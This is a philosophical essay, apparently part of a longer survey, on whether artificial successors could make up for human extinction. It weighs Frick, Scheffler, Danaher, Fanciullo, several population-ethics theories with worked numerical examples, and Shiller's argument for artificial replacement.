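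**Humanity's own value.** Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks the same of persons, species and languages. The right response to such value is usually to cherish the thing and help it survive, which doesn't require making more of it. This explains why most people would prefer that ten trillion people live one generation after another over a very long time, rather than all at once before vanishing. A concern only for the number of happy lives can't explain this preference, because the number is the same in both cases.

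Frick doesn't say how much this value matters. A successor with language, art and a moral sense would presumably have final value too, but that value wouldn't necessarily replace ours. When the last speaker of a language dies, a new language with equally good poetry does not make up for the loss. Whether a successor could make up for our extinction depends largely on whether we value humanity for abilities that others could share, or as one particular thing with its own history. Edited descendants would have a better claim to continue that history than machines would.

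**Meaning in our own lives.** In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that our lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody came after us. In one of his thought experiments, you will live a normal life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy everyone thirty days after your death. In another, the whole human race is infertile. Scheffler expects that both discoveries would fill us with despair. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in finding a cure that hardly anyone would live to use. Because infertility would shorten nobody's life, the despair in that case must be partly about strangers who will never exist. We don't usually behave as if we cared so much about them, but Hiller notes in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) that Scheffler thinks we value the future even more than the present, without realising it.

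**Unfinished projects.** The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long endeavours are incomplete. He regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a reason others should accept. Our species has spent most of its roughly 300,000 years in small bands of hunter-gatherers, and relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old, so it would be surprising if we had already learned most of what we can.

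Knutzen values progress itself, while Scheffler puts more emphasis on preserving the things we already care about, which an unchanging culture could do just as well. Knutzen also argues that not every worthy goal is a reason for humanity to go on. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than exploring space, but it matters only if people will exist, so it can't be a reason for them to exist. The hope of discovering whether we share the universe with other intelligent beings might be a reason for humanity to go on.

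A successor could take over this research, and a more intelligent one might finish it sooner. It is less clear that it would be finishing *our* business. A novelist who expects to die before finishing a book might be pleased for a friend to complete it from her notes, but less pleased for a stranger to do so. Once the research was finished, it would also no longer be a reason to care whether humans or a successor survived, whereas the loss of future welfare still would be.

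**Debts to the past.** Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that letting humanity end would wrong the many people who made grave sacrifices for later generations. They hold that these sacrifices are worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living.

Finneron-Burns replied in 2022 that it is unclear what must happen for the benefits of a sacrifice to be realised. If a soldier died fighting a tyranny, and four generations then lived in freedom before humanity came to a peaceful end, it is hard to believe that he died for nothing. One could insist that the benefits include the existence of more people, but Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without enough support, that existence is the kind of benefit their argument needs. If we do owe something to the dead for their sacrifices, whether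 successors could meet that obligation depends on what the dead hoped for. An astronomer who kept records for others to use might be content with uploads, while a woman who went hungry for her grandchildren's sake was probably thinking of human descendants.

| What extinction would take away | Would a successor make up for it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of the last generation | No | Nothing, since the deaths are irreversible |
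| The last generation's peace of mind | Partly | Whether people trust and welcome the successor |
| Future welfare | Fully | Whether successors live as well as humans would have |
| Science, art and moral progress | Science fully, the rest partly | Whether the doing matters as well as the result |
| The only moral agents we know of | Fully | Whether successors can recognise and act on moral reasons |
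| Humanity's final value | Partly | Whether we cherish its abilities or its particular history |
| Meaning in present lives | Partly, perhaps fully | Whether those who come after us have to be human |
| Unfinished projects | Mostly | Whether it matters who finishes them |
| The point of past sacrifices | Partly | What people made the sacrifices for |

These losses overlap, so simply adding them up would count some things more than once. For example, a single discovery of a new law of physics would be a scientific achievement and would complete unfinished work, and it might also give meaning to someone's past sacrifice.

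### A test with artificial offspring

Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that machines could be the later generations Scheffler thinks we need, and might even fill that role better than our biological children. His model is Data, the *Star Trek* android who builds a daughter. As Danaher defines them, artificial offspring would perceive the world much as we do and share many of our values, but be far less vulnerable to disease and decay.

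Danaher begins with Scheffler's claim that our lives get some of their meaning from the "collective afterlife", the people who go on living after we die. He adds that we have reason to pursue projects that make our lives more likely to have meaning. He argues that artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide the right sort of collective afterlife, so we have reason to create them. The benefit he has in mind is for people alive now, who can live with more hope. He doesn't claim that this reason outweighs every other, such as the danger that the machines might turn on us.

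The argument works only if machines count as the right sort of company. Danaher thinks the infertility case shows that they do. People despair in that case even if they never wanted children, so a genetic link to themselves can't be what matters. He concludes that it must be something more general, such as similar ways of thinking and similar projects, which machines could share. But the case doesn't support that conclusion, because it removes future humans and future beings who think like humans together, and we can't tell from it which of the two we would miss.

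Danaher also runs Scheffler's asteroid case again with machines. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and some disaster will destroy them all thirty days after you die. He thinks this would disturb us as much as the original. Perhaps it would, but they would be our only heirs by then, and people could mourn them even if they would have preferred human heirs. A better test would be to imagine that everyone is infertile and the last people are growing old, and that they then learn that capable and friendly androids will carry on after them. If the despair lifts completely, Danaher is right. This is only a guess, but most people would probably feel some relief and some remaining loss.

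Even with a thriving collective afterlife, some projects would lose their point. If the androids cannot get cancer, the cancer researcher's search for a cure would be as pointless as if nobody came after us. A composer's work might still matter, as long as the androids liked music.

The same difficulty affects Danaher's claim that machines would be *better* heirs. They could work tirelessly and travel between the stars, because they would not need oxygen or fear radiation. Creating them would not burden women with pregnancy, and their designers could spare them most pain. But each of these advantages makes them less like us, and Scheffler himself thinks that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable. Danaher replies that androids could still suffer accidents, attacks and power failures, and that pursuing knowledge, creating art and relieving suffering don't require a biological body.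 His reply is convincing for knowledge but less so for relieving suffering, which would take up very little of their time if they hardly suffered.

Durability may matter for another reason. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next to give its life meaning and the last one is left with nothing. Antti Kauppinen answered that the troubles of some remote generation need not affect ours. Danaher doesn't try to settle this, but suggests that we hedge by preferring heirs who could last longer.

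He also says that we could have both kinds of offspring at once, and he isn't proposing that we stop having biological offspring. His argument therefore supports creating machines that live beside humans, or that could carry on if humans died out for some other reason. It gives much less support to replacing humans who could have continued.

### Who could object?

In her 2017 paper *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns argues that most of the losses in the table could not make extinction *wrong*. She applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, because of what the principle would mean for them.

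She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from existing, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count. Someone who never exists has no interests that a principle could damage, and civilisation is not a person who could object. If everyone freely stays childless and nobody suffers for it, nobody has grounds to object, so the extinction is not wrong.

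It follows that the quality of a successor can't excuse what people do to bring it about. A government that sterilised its citizens to make room for artificial minds would wrong those citizens, however good the minds turned out to be. But if people built such minds and then freely chose to have no children, they would wrong nobody. The case is harder if most people make that choice and a minority is heartbroken to see humanity dwindle. The minority can object to its distress and to the loss of meaning Scheffler describes, since both happen to people who are alive. But preventing these harms might require forcing others to have children, and the people forced would seem to have the stronger objection.

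Contractualism is a theory of what we owe each other, so it leaves open whether extinction would be *bad*. An asteroid strike wouldn't wrong anybody, but we can still ask how bad it would be. Someone could accept all of Finneron-Burns's argument and still believe that a universe without music would be much poorer. Those who agree with Sidgwick that a universal refusal to have children would be a great crime have to reject the argument and explain how that crime could have no victim.

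### Is there value in humanity beyond the lives in it?

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) accepts that extinction would be bad because of the future it would prevent, but thinks the only loss would be welfare. On his *welfare aggregation view*, the value of humanity's future depends only on how many lives it would contain and how good they would be. He argues against *additional value views*, such as those of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, on which humanity's survival has some further value.

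He compares extinction with a series of possible futures. In this extinction, the last generation lives out its natural span, so no one dies early. Continuing is better than extinction if all future lives would be barely worth living, and worse if all of them would be barely *not* worth living. We can get from the first future to the second by making a single life slightly worse at each step, so at some step continuing must stop being better than extinction.

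Fanciullo imagines indefinitely many lives, but a thousand will do. Let each life be worth either +1 or −1, let *k* be the number of good lives, and let *V* be whatever additional value humanity's survival has. Extinction is worth 0, and continuing is worth

k − (1,000 − k) + V = 2k − 1,000 + V

If *V* is 0, the break-even point is 500 good lives, so continuing is better than extinction with 501 and worse with 499. Anyone who believes in additional value has to decide whether extinction is better than the future with 499 good lives, in which total welfare is −2. If it is, *V* must be less than 2, the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living. That is very little for something that Frick ranks with the wonders of nature. If continuing is better, *V* is greater than 2 and the break-even point is lower, at 450 good lives if *V* is 100 and 250 if *V* is 500.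 Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose.

A defender of additional value could deny that a future of slightly bad lives is worse than extinction. But Fanciullo can then restart the series with worse lives. To avoid every version of the argument, the defender would have to say that humanity should continue even if every life were miserable forever, which hardly anyone will accept.

The defender could also deny that the futures are precisely comparable with extinction. Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems greater, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Perhaps the futures near the middle of the series are related to extinction in the same way. This avoids a single break-even point, but the series still ends in a future definitely worse than extinction, and the defender can't say where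 the definitely worse futures begin.

The defender can also admit ignorance. There may be a correct value of *V* even if nobody knows it, and Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown otherwise. He thinks the ignorance should make us suspicious, but we are ignorant in the same way whenever two values conflict. Nobody can say exactly how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent one burglary, and few people conclude from this that privacy is worthless.

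The most promising reply is to reject the assumption that *V* stays the same however badly people live. Frick writes that our reason to preserve humanity would "presumably be outweighed or cancelled" if people's lives were not worth living. If misery *outweighs* humanity's value, *V* remains and Fanciullo can ask how large it is. But if misery *cancels* that value, *V* drops to 0 as soon as total welfare is negative, so the break-even point is no longer arbitrary.

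In the 2024 paper, Fanciullo answers that such a view would hardly differ from his own, since the two would disagree only about a future whose total welfare was exactly zero. That is true when the alternative is extinction, but the additional value *V* could still be enormous in every future where people live well. Mogensen points out that even if we are sure survival is good, the priority we should give to reducing the risk of extinction may depend on *how* good it is, and a large *V* would raise that priority greatly. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo accepts that many views of this conditional kind avoid the objections, though he thinks they face a further challenge.

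They do have a drawback. If *V* is 500 whenever total welfare is not negative, a future with 500 good lives is worth 500 and a future with 499 is worth −2. One person's slightly worse life removes the whole value of humanity. The defender can avoid this sudden drop by letting *V* shrink gradually as welfare falls, but then has to explain why *V* depends on welfare at all. A cathedral is no less beautiful because its builders were unhappy. Perhaps welfare affects humanity's value because humanity is made of people, while a cathedral isn't made of its builders.

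The size of *V* also affects how much a successor could make up for. Suppose a successor would enjoy exactly as much welfare, *W*, as humans would have, but would neither inherit humanity's additional value nor have any of its own. Then

r = W / (W + V)

On Fanciullo's view *V* is 0, so *r* is 1 and the successor makes up for everything except the harm done in the transition. If *V* is half of *W*, *r* is about 0.67, just below the 0.71 at which the colony of artificial minds became worth building. Somebody who valued humanity that much for its own sake should therefore refuse to build the colony, even if the machines would be as happy as we are.

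## What does population ethics say about a future with different people in it?

Someone who thinks humanity's future is valuable only because of the lives in it still has to compare those lives with successors' lives. The comparison is difficult because the two futures would contain entirely different individuals, and probably different numbers of them. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with such choices, contains theories that disagree widely. In one simple example, *r* can be 6.4, −8 or undefined, depending on the theory.

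### The non-identity problem

Suppose a couple could conceive a child now, while the mother has a temporary illness that would damage the child's health, or wait three months until she recovers. If they wait, a different sperm will fertilise a different egg, so they will have a different child, who will be healthy and have a much better life. If they don't wait, the sick child will still have a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so it is hard to say that they have harmed her. They haven't harmed the healthy child either, because she never exists. Yet most people think the couple should wait. The non-identity problem is that one choice can seem worse than another even though it is worse for nobody.

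Parfit, who made the problem famous, thought it makes no difference that the children are different people. On his view, having Eve instead of Ada is just as objectionable as leaving Eve at a welfare level of 1 when a cure would have raised her to 10. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, is less sure, and mentions a counterexample from David Boonin. If Eve is a horse living a good horse's life, with its modest welfare, it doesn't seem wrong to create her rather than a human who would live better.

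Large decisions also affect who exists across whole populations. A new technology changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and after enough generations perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it. So if successors replace humanity, the later humans who never live have lost nothing. Likewise, a society that created successors who barely got by, when it could have created different ones who flourished, would not have made the successors it created worse off.

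### Why most theories ignore who exists

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Most of the standard ones avoid the non-identity problem by ranking outcomes without regard to who exists in them. They satisfy a principle that Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, calls Anonymity: two populations are equally good if they have the same number of lives at each level of welfare. Ada's future is then better than Eve's simply because 10 is more than 1.

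Under anonymity, a population is represented only by a list of welfare levels, which doesn't show whether each one belongs to a human, an upload or a machine. Theories that accept anonymity are still compatible with the view that humanity might have value of its own. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that philosophers in this field usually assume they can hold other values, such as a shared culture, fixed while they compare welfare. That assumption is reasonable for two human populations with the same culture, but less so when only one of the futures has any humans in it. Anyone who agrees with Frick that humanity has final value will therefore have to add that value separately.

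### Three futures

Suppose that ten billion people are alive now, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. Three futures are possible:

- In the human future, another 100 billion humans live, with a welfare of 50 each.
- In the successor future, there are no more humans, and 400 billion successors live, with a welfare of 80 each.
- In the empty future, nobody comes after the present people.

The present people live equally well in all three. If *n* is the number of people who ever live, *a* is their average welfare and *c* is a constant, three standard axiologies are:

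- Total view: value = n × a
- Average view: value = a
- Critical-level view: value = n × (a − c)

The critical-level view counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above *c*. The table sets *c* at 60 and gives totals in billions. The last row shows the narrow person-affecting view, which adds up the welfare of only those people who exist in every available future.

| View | Human future | Successor future | Empty future | *r* |
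|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,500 | 32,500 | 500 | 6.4 |
| Average | 50 | About 79 | 50 | Undefined |
| Critical level of 60 | −1,100 | 7,900 | −100 | −8, on a reversed scale |
| Narrow person-affecting | 500 | 500 | 500 | Undefined |

### The total view

On the total view, *r* is (32,500 − 500) / (5,500 − 500), or 6.4, because there are four times as many successors as later humans and each has 1.6 times as much welfare. A larger population can also make up for poorer lives. If each successor's welfare were only 20, *r* would still be 1.6. Both values are above 1, as Shiller's case for replacing humanity requires.

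The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that for any population, however large and happy, some much larger one in which every life is barely worth living would be better. In the example, 33 trillion successors at a welfare of 1 would be better than 400 billion at 80.

Some philosophers reply that we should accept this conclusion and distrust our reaction to it. Greaves cites Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who think the reaction comes from bias. It is hard to picture 33 trillion lives, or to feel that they contain more good than 400 billion do. We can also easily imagine a life "barely worth living" as a wretched one, when by definition it is slightly good for the person living it. But the objection doesn't depend only on imagination, because someone can understand the numbers and still think that a future without any great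 happiness, love or achievement has lost something that more lives can't replace.

### The average view

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives at 1 would lower the average. It also makes the human future exactly as good as the empty one, since adding people at 50 to people at 50 does not change the average, and *r* is therefore undefined. Greaves and Ord observe that the continuation of humanity is extremely important on the total view but a matter of relative indifference on the average view.

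On the average view, adding people with good but below-average lives can be worse than adding people with miserable lives. Suppose the present ten billion people have lives at 50, and we could add either 100 billion people at 40 or one billion at −5. Adding the good lives would lower the average to about 41, while adding the miserable ones would lower it only to 45, so the average view implies that we should add the miserable people. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. A defender can reply that both additions are bad on this view and that adding the miserable people is only the lesser evil. But this does little to help, because it is hard to see what is bad about adding 100 billion people who are glad to be alive and hurt nobody.

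### Critical levels and ranges

With a critical level of 60, the human future is worse than the empty one, because each new human subtracts 10. The successors each add 20, so their future is by far the best. On the reversed scale, an *r* of −8 means that the successor future is better than extinction by eight times as much as the human future is worse. In general,

r = 4(80 − c) / (50 − c)

which is 6.4 when *c* is 0, 10 when *c* is 30, and 124 when *c* is 49. *r* rises so steeply because the human future becomes hardly better than nothing.

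A critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding lives at 1 makes things worse. But it also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If the level is 60, adding 100 billion humans at 50 lowers the value by 1,000, while adding ten billion people at −5 lowers it by only 650. An obvious objection is that 60 is far too high, because adding lives as good as ours shouldn't count as making things worse. However, Greaves points out that a low level also has a problem. If *c* is 2, enough lives at 3 will be better than any population of wonderful lives, which is nearly as bad as the Repugnant Conclusion.

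Thornley adds that any single critical level makes tiny differences matter too much. Suppose two long lives, full of triumphs and disasters, are identical except that one includes an extra hangnail. If the critical level falls between them, a single life without the hangnail is better than a trillion lives with it.

Some philosophers therefore use a critical *range*. They count one future as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every critical level in the range. With a range from 0 to 60, the successor future is better than both of the others. The human and empty futures are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, so *r* doesn't exist. This fits the common feeling that there is no fact about whether adding an ordinary happy person is better.

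But the neutral lives can also cancel out real harm, a problem that the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. Suppose that humanity could continue only if the present people's welfare fell from 50 to 0. At a critical level of 0, the human future would then be worth 5,000 and the empty future 500. At a level of 60, they would be worth −1,600 and −100. The ranking depends on the level, so the two futures are still incommensurable, and the view doesn't imply that ruining ten billion lives to add supposedly neutral ones makes things worse.

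### Two compromises with the average view

*Variable-value* theories multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit, so they behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. If that function is n / (n + 100), with *n* in billions, the human, successor and empty futures are worth about 26.2, 63.7 and 4.5, and *r* is about 2.7. The successors' larger population still counts in their favour, but less than on the total view. The limit prevents the Repugnant Conclusion, although the Sadistic Conclusion returns for large populations.

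The average view also gives different results once we count everyone. The average of 50 left out everyone who has already died, and any animals we count. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Tarsney and Thomas show that a large enough background population, unaffected by our choices, makes the average view agree in practice with an additive one. Suppose that the background contains 100 trillion lives with an average welfare of 10. The averages for the human, successor and empty futures become about 10.044, 10.283 and 10.004, which makes *r* about 7, as it would be on a critical-level view with *c* at 10. So on the average view, human survival is neutral only if future people would live about as well as the average creature in history.

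### Person-affecting views and the asymmetry

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The narrow person-affecting view is the literal version of this claim. The ten billion present people have the same welfare in all three futures, so this view ranks the three equally.

The narrow view absurdly implies that even if every successor lived in agony, the successor future would rank equal to the others. Adding an irrelevant option can also change the view's rankings. Suppose we can give the same 100 billion future humans a welfare level of either 50 or 30. If these are the only options, the humans will exist either way, and the view implies that we should give them 50. If we could also choose to have no more people, those humans would no longer exist in every available future, and the view would imply that it doesn't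 matter which level they get.

Most people who like Narveson's slogan therefore accept the *asymmetry*, the view that we should not create people who would have miserable lives but have no duty to create people who would have happy ones. Thomas explains the motivation in terms of complaints. If we create someone who suffers, that person can complain, but if we fail to create someone who would have been happy, nobody can. Knutsson defends the asymmetry against the objection that it makes extinction seem harmless. He replies that examples about extinction bring in other things we care about, such as the loss of a species and its culture.

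Taken by itself, the idea about complaints makes extinction look attractive. If even one billion of the 100 billion later humans had lives at −5, they could complain about the human future, but nobody could complain about the empty one. Thomas avoids this result by letting good lives offset bad ones without outweighing them. The 99 billion good lives can then make it permissible, but not obligatory, to let humanity continue.

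Thomas also describes *wide* person-affecting views, which accept Parfit's answer to the non-identity problem and care how well off future people are, even if different people would exist otherwise. They compare futures two at a time. Let X be the future with at least as many people. One such view measures the reason to choose X over Y as

R = (P_X − P_Y) + m(a_X − a_Y) + min[0, (k − m)a_X]

*P* is the total welfare of the people who exist in both futures. X has *k* other people with an average welfare of *a_X*, and Y has *m* other people with an average of *a_Y*. The middle term compares equal numbers of other people from each future, as if those in X had replaced those in Y. The last term covers the surplus people in X, who count only if their lives are bad on average. We should choose X if *R* is positive and Y if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is 0.

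Compared with the human future, the successor future has an *R* of 100 × (80 − 50), or 3,000, so we should choose the successors. But when we compare either of these futures with the empty one, *R* is 0. No ranking of the three futures fits these verdicts, so there is no *r*. If the empty future were as good as each of the others, the human and successor futures would have to be equally good.

To choose among all three futures, Thomas borrows a method from voting theory. It rules out an option if a chain of reasons leads from it to another option and no equally strong chain leads back. In the example, it permits the successor future and the empty future but not the human one. Similarly, a couple needn't have a child, but if they do, they should have Ada rather than Eve. Still, it is startling that the method would allow humanity to let itself die out or make way for successors, but not to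 carry on.

A defender could resist that verdict by appealing to Boonin's horse. Thomas suggests that we might treat two possible humans as counterparts, but not a human and a horse. If successors were not counterparts of humans either, we could choose any of the three futures. The defender would then have to explain why a difference of kind matters so much, and uploads with human memories would be harder to distinguish from humans than horses are. Thomas also limits the theory to impartial concern for welfare, so humanity's final value could still be a reason to preserve it.

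### Changing the example

Suppose first that creating the successors halves the welfare of the present people, from 50 to 25, which lowers the total welfare in the successor future by 250. Next, suppose that the present people stay at 50 but the successors feel nothing. Finally, suppose that the successors do have feelings, but each has a welfare of −5. In the table, ">" means "better than" and "=" means "equally good".

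| View | Successors at 80 | Present people lose half | Successors feel nothing | Successors at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Successors > humans > nobody | Same | Humans > successors = nobody | Humans > nobody > successors |
| Average | Successors > humans = nobody | Same | All equal | Humans = nobody > successors |
| Critical level of 60 | Successors > nobody > humans | Same | Successors = nobody > humans | Nobody > humans > successors |
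| Narrow person-affecting | All equal | Humans = nobody > successors | All equal | All equal |
| Wide, with the asymmetry | Successors or nobody permitted | Only nobody permitted | All permitted | Humans or nobody permitted |

The halving does not change the ranking on the total, average and critical-level views, because a loss of 250 units is tiny beside the successors' 32,000 units of welfare. On the total view, *r* stays at 6.4, and the harm to present people is counted separately. On the narrow view, only that harm counts.

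The wide view gives the strangest answer. We should still choose the successors over the humans, by 2,750, but we should choose the empty future over the successors, by 250. Because these reasons lead from the human future to the successor future and then to the empty one, the method forbids the human future, even though it would have been permissible if we couldn't create successors. Thomas calls this kind of view *hard*, because it never permits creating happy people at a cost to those who exist anyway. On a *soft* view, the happiness of 400 billion successors can offset that cost, so the successor future is permissible again, but the human future is still forbidden.

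Successors that feel nothing have an *r* of 0 on the total view. The table assumes that they are not members of the population. Counting them as 400 billion people with a welfare of 0 would not change the total, but it would lower the average to about 1.2 and the critical-level value to −24,100. Anyone who holds the average or critical-level view therefore needs to know whether such machines count as members of the population, which may be impossible to find out.

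When the successors have a welfare level of −5, *r* is −0.4 on the total view, and every theory except the narrow one ranks them last or forbids creating them. So people who disagree about whether happy successors would be an improvement can still agree that it is important not to create miserable ones.

### Why no theory satisfies everyone

A short argument shows how hard it is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It starts with ten billion people at welfare level 50. The first step raises them all to 51 and adds a trillion people at level 1. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the original people gain and the added people have lives worth living. The second step puts everyone at level 2. This seems better still, because total welfare rises from 1,510 billion to 2,020 billion and inequality disappears. If both steps are sound, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next,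 then a world of just over a trillion people at level 2 is better than one of ten billion at level 50.

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of more rigorous results of this kind. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) shows that any axiology based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions must have at least one of three counterintuitive consequences. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more plausible one, and still derives a contradiction. The things we want from a theory are inconsistent, so we have to give something up rather than look for a cleverer formula. One option is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and closely related conclusions, which Greaves notes would escape all the existing theorems at once. Another, which Thomas explores in *Topics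 in Population Ethics* (2016), is to say that it is sometimes vague which population is better. Giving up consequentialism doesn't help, because Arrhenius has shown that similar contradictions arise for claims about what we ought to choose.

### Recent middle positions

Thomas tests the asymmetry on a choice about extinction. If we do nothing, a great future will probably follow, but there are small, equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future, in which lives are on average barely worth living and many are bad. With the same sacrifice from present people, we could replace either the chance of extinction or the chance of a drab future with an equal chance of a great one. Under Thomas's hard views, both narrow and wide, we should prevent the drab future. Under the soft views, we may prevent either. Under all four views, doing nothing is wrong if the bad lives in the drab future would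 outweigh the sacrifice. So the asymmetry weakens the case for preventing extinction, but it can still require sacrifices for people in the distant future.

Thornley's compromise starts from the observation that there is often no exact rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. A child may find that eating five Brussels sprouts to get some jelly is neither worth it nor not worth it, and the same may be true of eating four. The *Imprecise Exchange Rates View* therefore scores happiness and suffering separately and combines them using a range of weights. One life or population is better than another only if it does at least as well on every weighting and better on some.

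Suppose each later human has 250 units of happiness and 150 of suffering, while each successor has 160 of happiness and no suffering. Suppose also that the weight on happiness can range from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on suffering. Equal weights give the familiar 50 and 80. At 0.4, a human life is worth 10 and a successor's 64, which makes *r* 25.6. At 0.6, they are worth 90 and 96, and *r* is about 4.3. The successor future is better on every weighting, but there is no fact about exactly how much better. An unfeeling machine scores 0 on every weighting, so it can't cancel out anyone's welfare, whereas with a critical range it can. The view also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. It doesn't avoid every form of the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough lives with a little happiness and no suffering are still better than any population of wonderful lives.

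Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* argues against critical levels and ranges altogether. These views subtract something for every life, so the value they assign depends on where one life stops and another starts. Uploading shows why this is a problem. Suppose a woman has a welfare of 25 before she is uploaded, and the upload has a welfare of 40. With a critical level of 60, the two together are worth 65 − 60 = 5 if they are one life, but (25 − 60) + (40 − 60) = −55 if they are two. On the total view, they are worth 65 either way.

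Thornley imagines a machine that replaces a man's cells, a few at a time, with those of a new person. At some setting, replacing just a few more cells turns one life into two, and the value of the outcome plunges. A defender of the view can make the drop gradual by increasing the subtraction as the connection between the two parts of the life weakens. But the defender still has to consider whether a new life might continue an earlier one. If scientists could duplicate Tutankhamun, whether they should do so or create an entirely new person might depend on whether the duplicate would resume a life that stopped more than 3,000 years ago.

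Thornley concludes that we should have more confidence in the total view, and so put more effort into humanity's long-term survival. The argument counts against critical levels, but it doesn't make the Repugnant Conclusion any less troubling. The total view also doesn't favour human survival in particular, and in the three-futures example it implies that we should choose the successors.

### Do copies count?

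All the calculations so far have treated 400 billion successors as 400 billion separate sources of value, which may be wrong if the successors are copies. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) imagines that we could either run the life of one terminally ill woman, Alice, many times on computers, or run the lives of the same number of different people once each. Every run is isolated from the others and from the world, and Alice has exactly the same experiences in each of hers. Copying one scan would probably be much cheaper than scanning many people, so if all that matters is how many lives there are and how well each goes, we should make the copies.

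Kent finds this hard to accept, and distinguishes two ways of denying it. According to *replication futility*, a second identical run of Alice's life adds no value. According to *replication inferiority*, many runs of her life are worth less than the same number of different lives. The reason is roughly that the universe already contains everything her life had to offer, not that Alice would get bored, since no run remembers another. It may also be unfair that Alice gets a life many times over while the others get none.

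This can change *r* enormously. Suppose that each distinct successor life runs *k* times. If futility is true, the total view gives

r = 6.4 / k

With seven copies of each life, *r* falls below 1 and the human future is better. With a thousand copies, *r* is 0.0064. On a milder view, each further copy might count half as much as the one before, but then no number of copies would be worth more than two lives.

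Making the copies slightly different would not avoid the problem. Kent argues that if an exact copy adds nothing, a copy in which one patch of colour briefly looks different can add hardly anything. We would then need a measure of how similar two lives are, and it is not obvious how similar they must be before the second counts for less. The lives of two worker ants may be nearly the same, and a large enough population might also contain nearly identical human lives. Few people would want to say that a person's life counts for less because somebody else has lived a very similar one.

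Suffering makes replication futility harder to believe. If the 400 billion successors at −5 were all copies of one unhappy life, futility would imply that running that life 400 billion times was no worse than running it once. Yet each run would contain somebody in distress, and the earlier runs would not make that distress any less bad for them. One could say that copies of bad lives count fully while copies of good lives don't, but that would be another asymmetry to explain. Replication inferiority is easier to defend, because it allows every copy's welfare to count and adds that variety is valuable too. If variety is valuable, a list of welfare levels leaves out something that matters about a population.

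## Should humanity make way for beings with better lives?

Several theories in population ethics rank a future of happy successors above a human one. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can build creatures with much better lives than ours, it would be good and decent of humanity to replace itself with them.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. It has four premises:

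1. We will be able to create artificial minds that have every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness, happiness, friendship and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to make these minds without our vices.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that now support humans would produce more well-being if they went to artificial creatures.

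Shiller sketches a defence of the view that artificial minds could be conscious in a footnote, though he doesn't try to prove it. If neurons control our behaviour and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, engineers could build a creature that acts just as we do. There would then be "considerable pressure" to believe that it has experiences too. Shiller thinks it is reasonable to doubt this, but risky to rest the whole case against replacement on that doubt. Anyone who opposes replacement only because they think machines can't feel would have to support it if a better theory of consciousness showed that machines can.

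The claim about vices relies on evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we age, want things we can't have, give in to temptation and treat outsiders cruelly. A designer starting afresh would not need to copy any of these traits. But the designers would be people with the same vices, and they might prefer obedient workers to happy ones. Shiller's argument requires that they would try to create good lives, not just that they could.

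Shiller's argument relies mainly on a duty to benefit future generations, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from the widely accepted view that we shouldn't make ourselves a little richer when doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even though the people who suffered would not have existed without that choice.

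If our choices determine who will exist, it is hard to argue that harming the future is worse than failing to improve it, because neither option makes any particular future person worse off. One option leads to a population with more well-being than the other, so a rule against choosing less is also a rule in favour of choosing more. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if benefits could not offset those harms.

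This is persuasive when the same number of individuals will exist either way, but part of the gain from replacement comes from larger numbers. If the Earth could support either ten billion humans with a welfare of 50 or thirty billion artificial creatures with a welfare of 80, replacement would add 1,900 billion units of welfare. Only 300 billion of that comes from replacing ten billion lives with better ones, and the other 1,600 billion comes from twenty billion additional lives. Someone can agree with Shiller about global warming without thinking that additional lives are a gain.

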